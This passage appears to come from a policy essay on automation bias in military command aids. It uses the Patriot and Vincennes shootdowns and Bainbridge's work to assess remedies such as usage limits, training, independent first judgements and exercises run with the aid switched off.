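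The overall accuracy of a command aid that looks for rare events, such as an enemy breakthrough, would be a poor guide to whether to believe a particular warning.

The U.S. Navy's Aegis system does much the same job as Patriot, but the Navy chose to rely more on people. Several qualified sailors help to identify each aircraft, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty. Yet in 1988 the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were also fighting Iranian boats, reported a descending military aircraft.

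The Patriot crews relied too much on wrong information, but the crew of the *Vincennes* made too little use of information that was correct, so teaching staff to distrust a machine can also kill people. The comparison does not show which service had the better policy, because it covers only a handful of incidents fifteen years apart, with different threats and different air traffic.

Other researchers doubt that the crews' attitudes were the main problem. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) explains both the *Vincennes* and the 2003 Patriot shootings by flaws in how the military buys and develops software. In an earlier Patriot failure, the computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had a correction, but did not treat it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Training crews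 to be more sceptical would not have fixed that fault. The Defense Science Board blamed the 2003 shootings on a series of human and machine failures, including problems with Patriot's displays, software and operating rules, so both explanations are probably partly right.

Under-reliance can also come from everyday frustration. Bainbridge knew of a plant where operators switched the controls to manual at night unless a manager was present. She also cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because people still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. A staff that plans everything by hand and then reads the aid's version may have the same problem.

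### Which remedies have evidence behind them

CSET recommends that commanders decide in advance when, where and for what purposes their staff may use an aid. A commander might allow it to summarise reports but not to calculate march times. CSET also wants operators to train and qualify, with examinations for those involved in lethal operations. It recommends regular certification of units, an officer in each unit responsible for AI, and records of system faults and user mistakes. These measures are reasonable, and some copy existing military safety programmes, but they are recommendations and not tested results.

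Limiting an aid to a narrow task lets testers check it much more thoroughly. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues mention software that uses an image to work out which ground an observer can see. A tester can compare its answers with the real view from a hill, but nobody can check a "battle buddy" against every question a staff might ask. Written limits still have to work when staff are busy, however, and the second Patriot shooting shows that new rules can fail when crews and equipment stay the same.

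The West Point results give some indirect support for training on an aid's failures. But the study did not compare people who took a course with a similar group who did not, so the effect of training remains unproven. If Horowitz and Kahn's curve is causal, a short introduction to AI could make things worse by moving people from ignorance to overconfidence. An army could test the training fairly cheaply by teaching half of a class about an aid's typical mistakes, giving the other half an ordinary introduction, and asking everyone to judge the same mixture of sound and faulty plans. It should count good plans that officers reject as well as bad ones that they accept.

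Of these remedies, asking people to reach their own view first has the best support, though the evidence comes from outside military headquarters. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people think critically about a machine's output and verify it independently. The machine's explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are simplistic or too demanding to follow, so asking a language model to justify its plan is a poor substitute for checking the plan.

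Preparing a full human plan every time would cancel much of the aid's advantage in speed. Instead, one officer could write down the enemy's likely position, the time the move will take and the main danger before opening the aid's plan. The staff could reserve full independent plans for decisions that risk many lives. They would need to write those plans without seeing the aid's, since an officer who has seen its answer can easily reproduce it.

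Exercises can measure how well these checks work. Organisers could insert 50 faulty plans into the aid's normal output over several days and count how many the staff catch. If they catch 40, their true detection rate is probably between 67 and 89 per cent, which is precise enough to show a serious problem. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a system's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Organisers should therefore plant faults only in exercises and tell the staff afterwards which ones they planted.

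Exercises with the aid switched off address skill loss more directly. Bainbridge proposed that operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impossible. For extreme situations, she wanted training to teach general strategies instead of specific responses, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that command judgement develops through practice and that repeated deference to software erodes it. They recommend exercises in which people challenge the machine's reasoning, and fallback methods that need no computer. Their argument is theoretical and does not establish how much practice is enough.

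How an army runs an exercise without the aid affects what it learns. If organisers announce the exercise in advance, planners will prepare, and the army won't learn how long they need to rebuild their picture of a battle already under way. If organisers switch off the aid but leave the network on, the staff can ask division for a plan, and division may produce it with its own aid. Switching off both without warning is a harder test and closer to what jamming would do. It would also show whether a headquarters that has reduced its staff still has enough people to plan by hand, however skilled they are.

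To find out how often staff need to practise planning without the aid, an army could time three groups of planners on a task done by hand and score their plans. One group would then practise every month, another every six months and the third not at all, and all three would repeat a similar task after a year. The army would need to score new arrivals separately, because someone who has never planned by hand needs teaching and not just a reminder.
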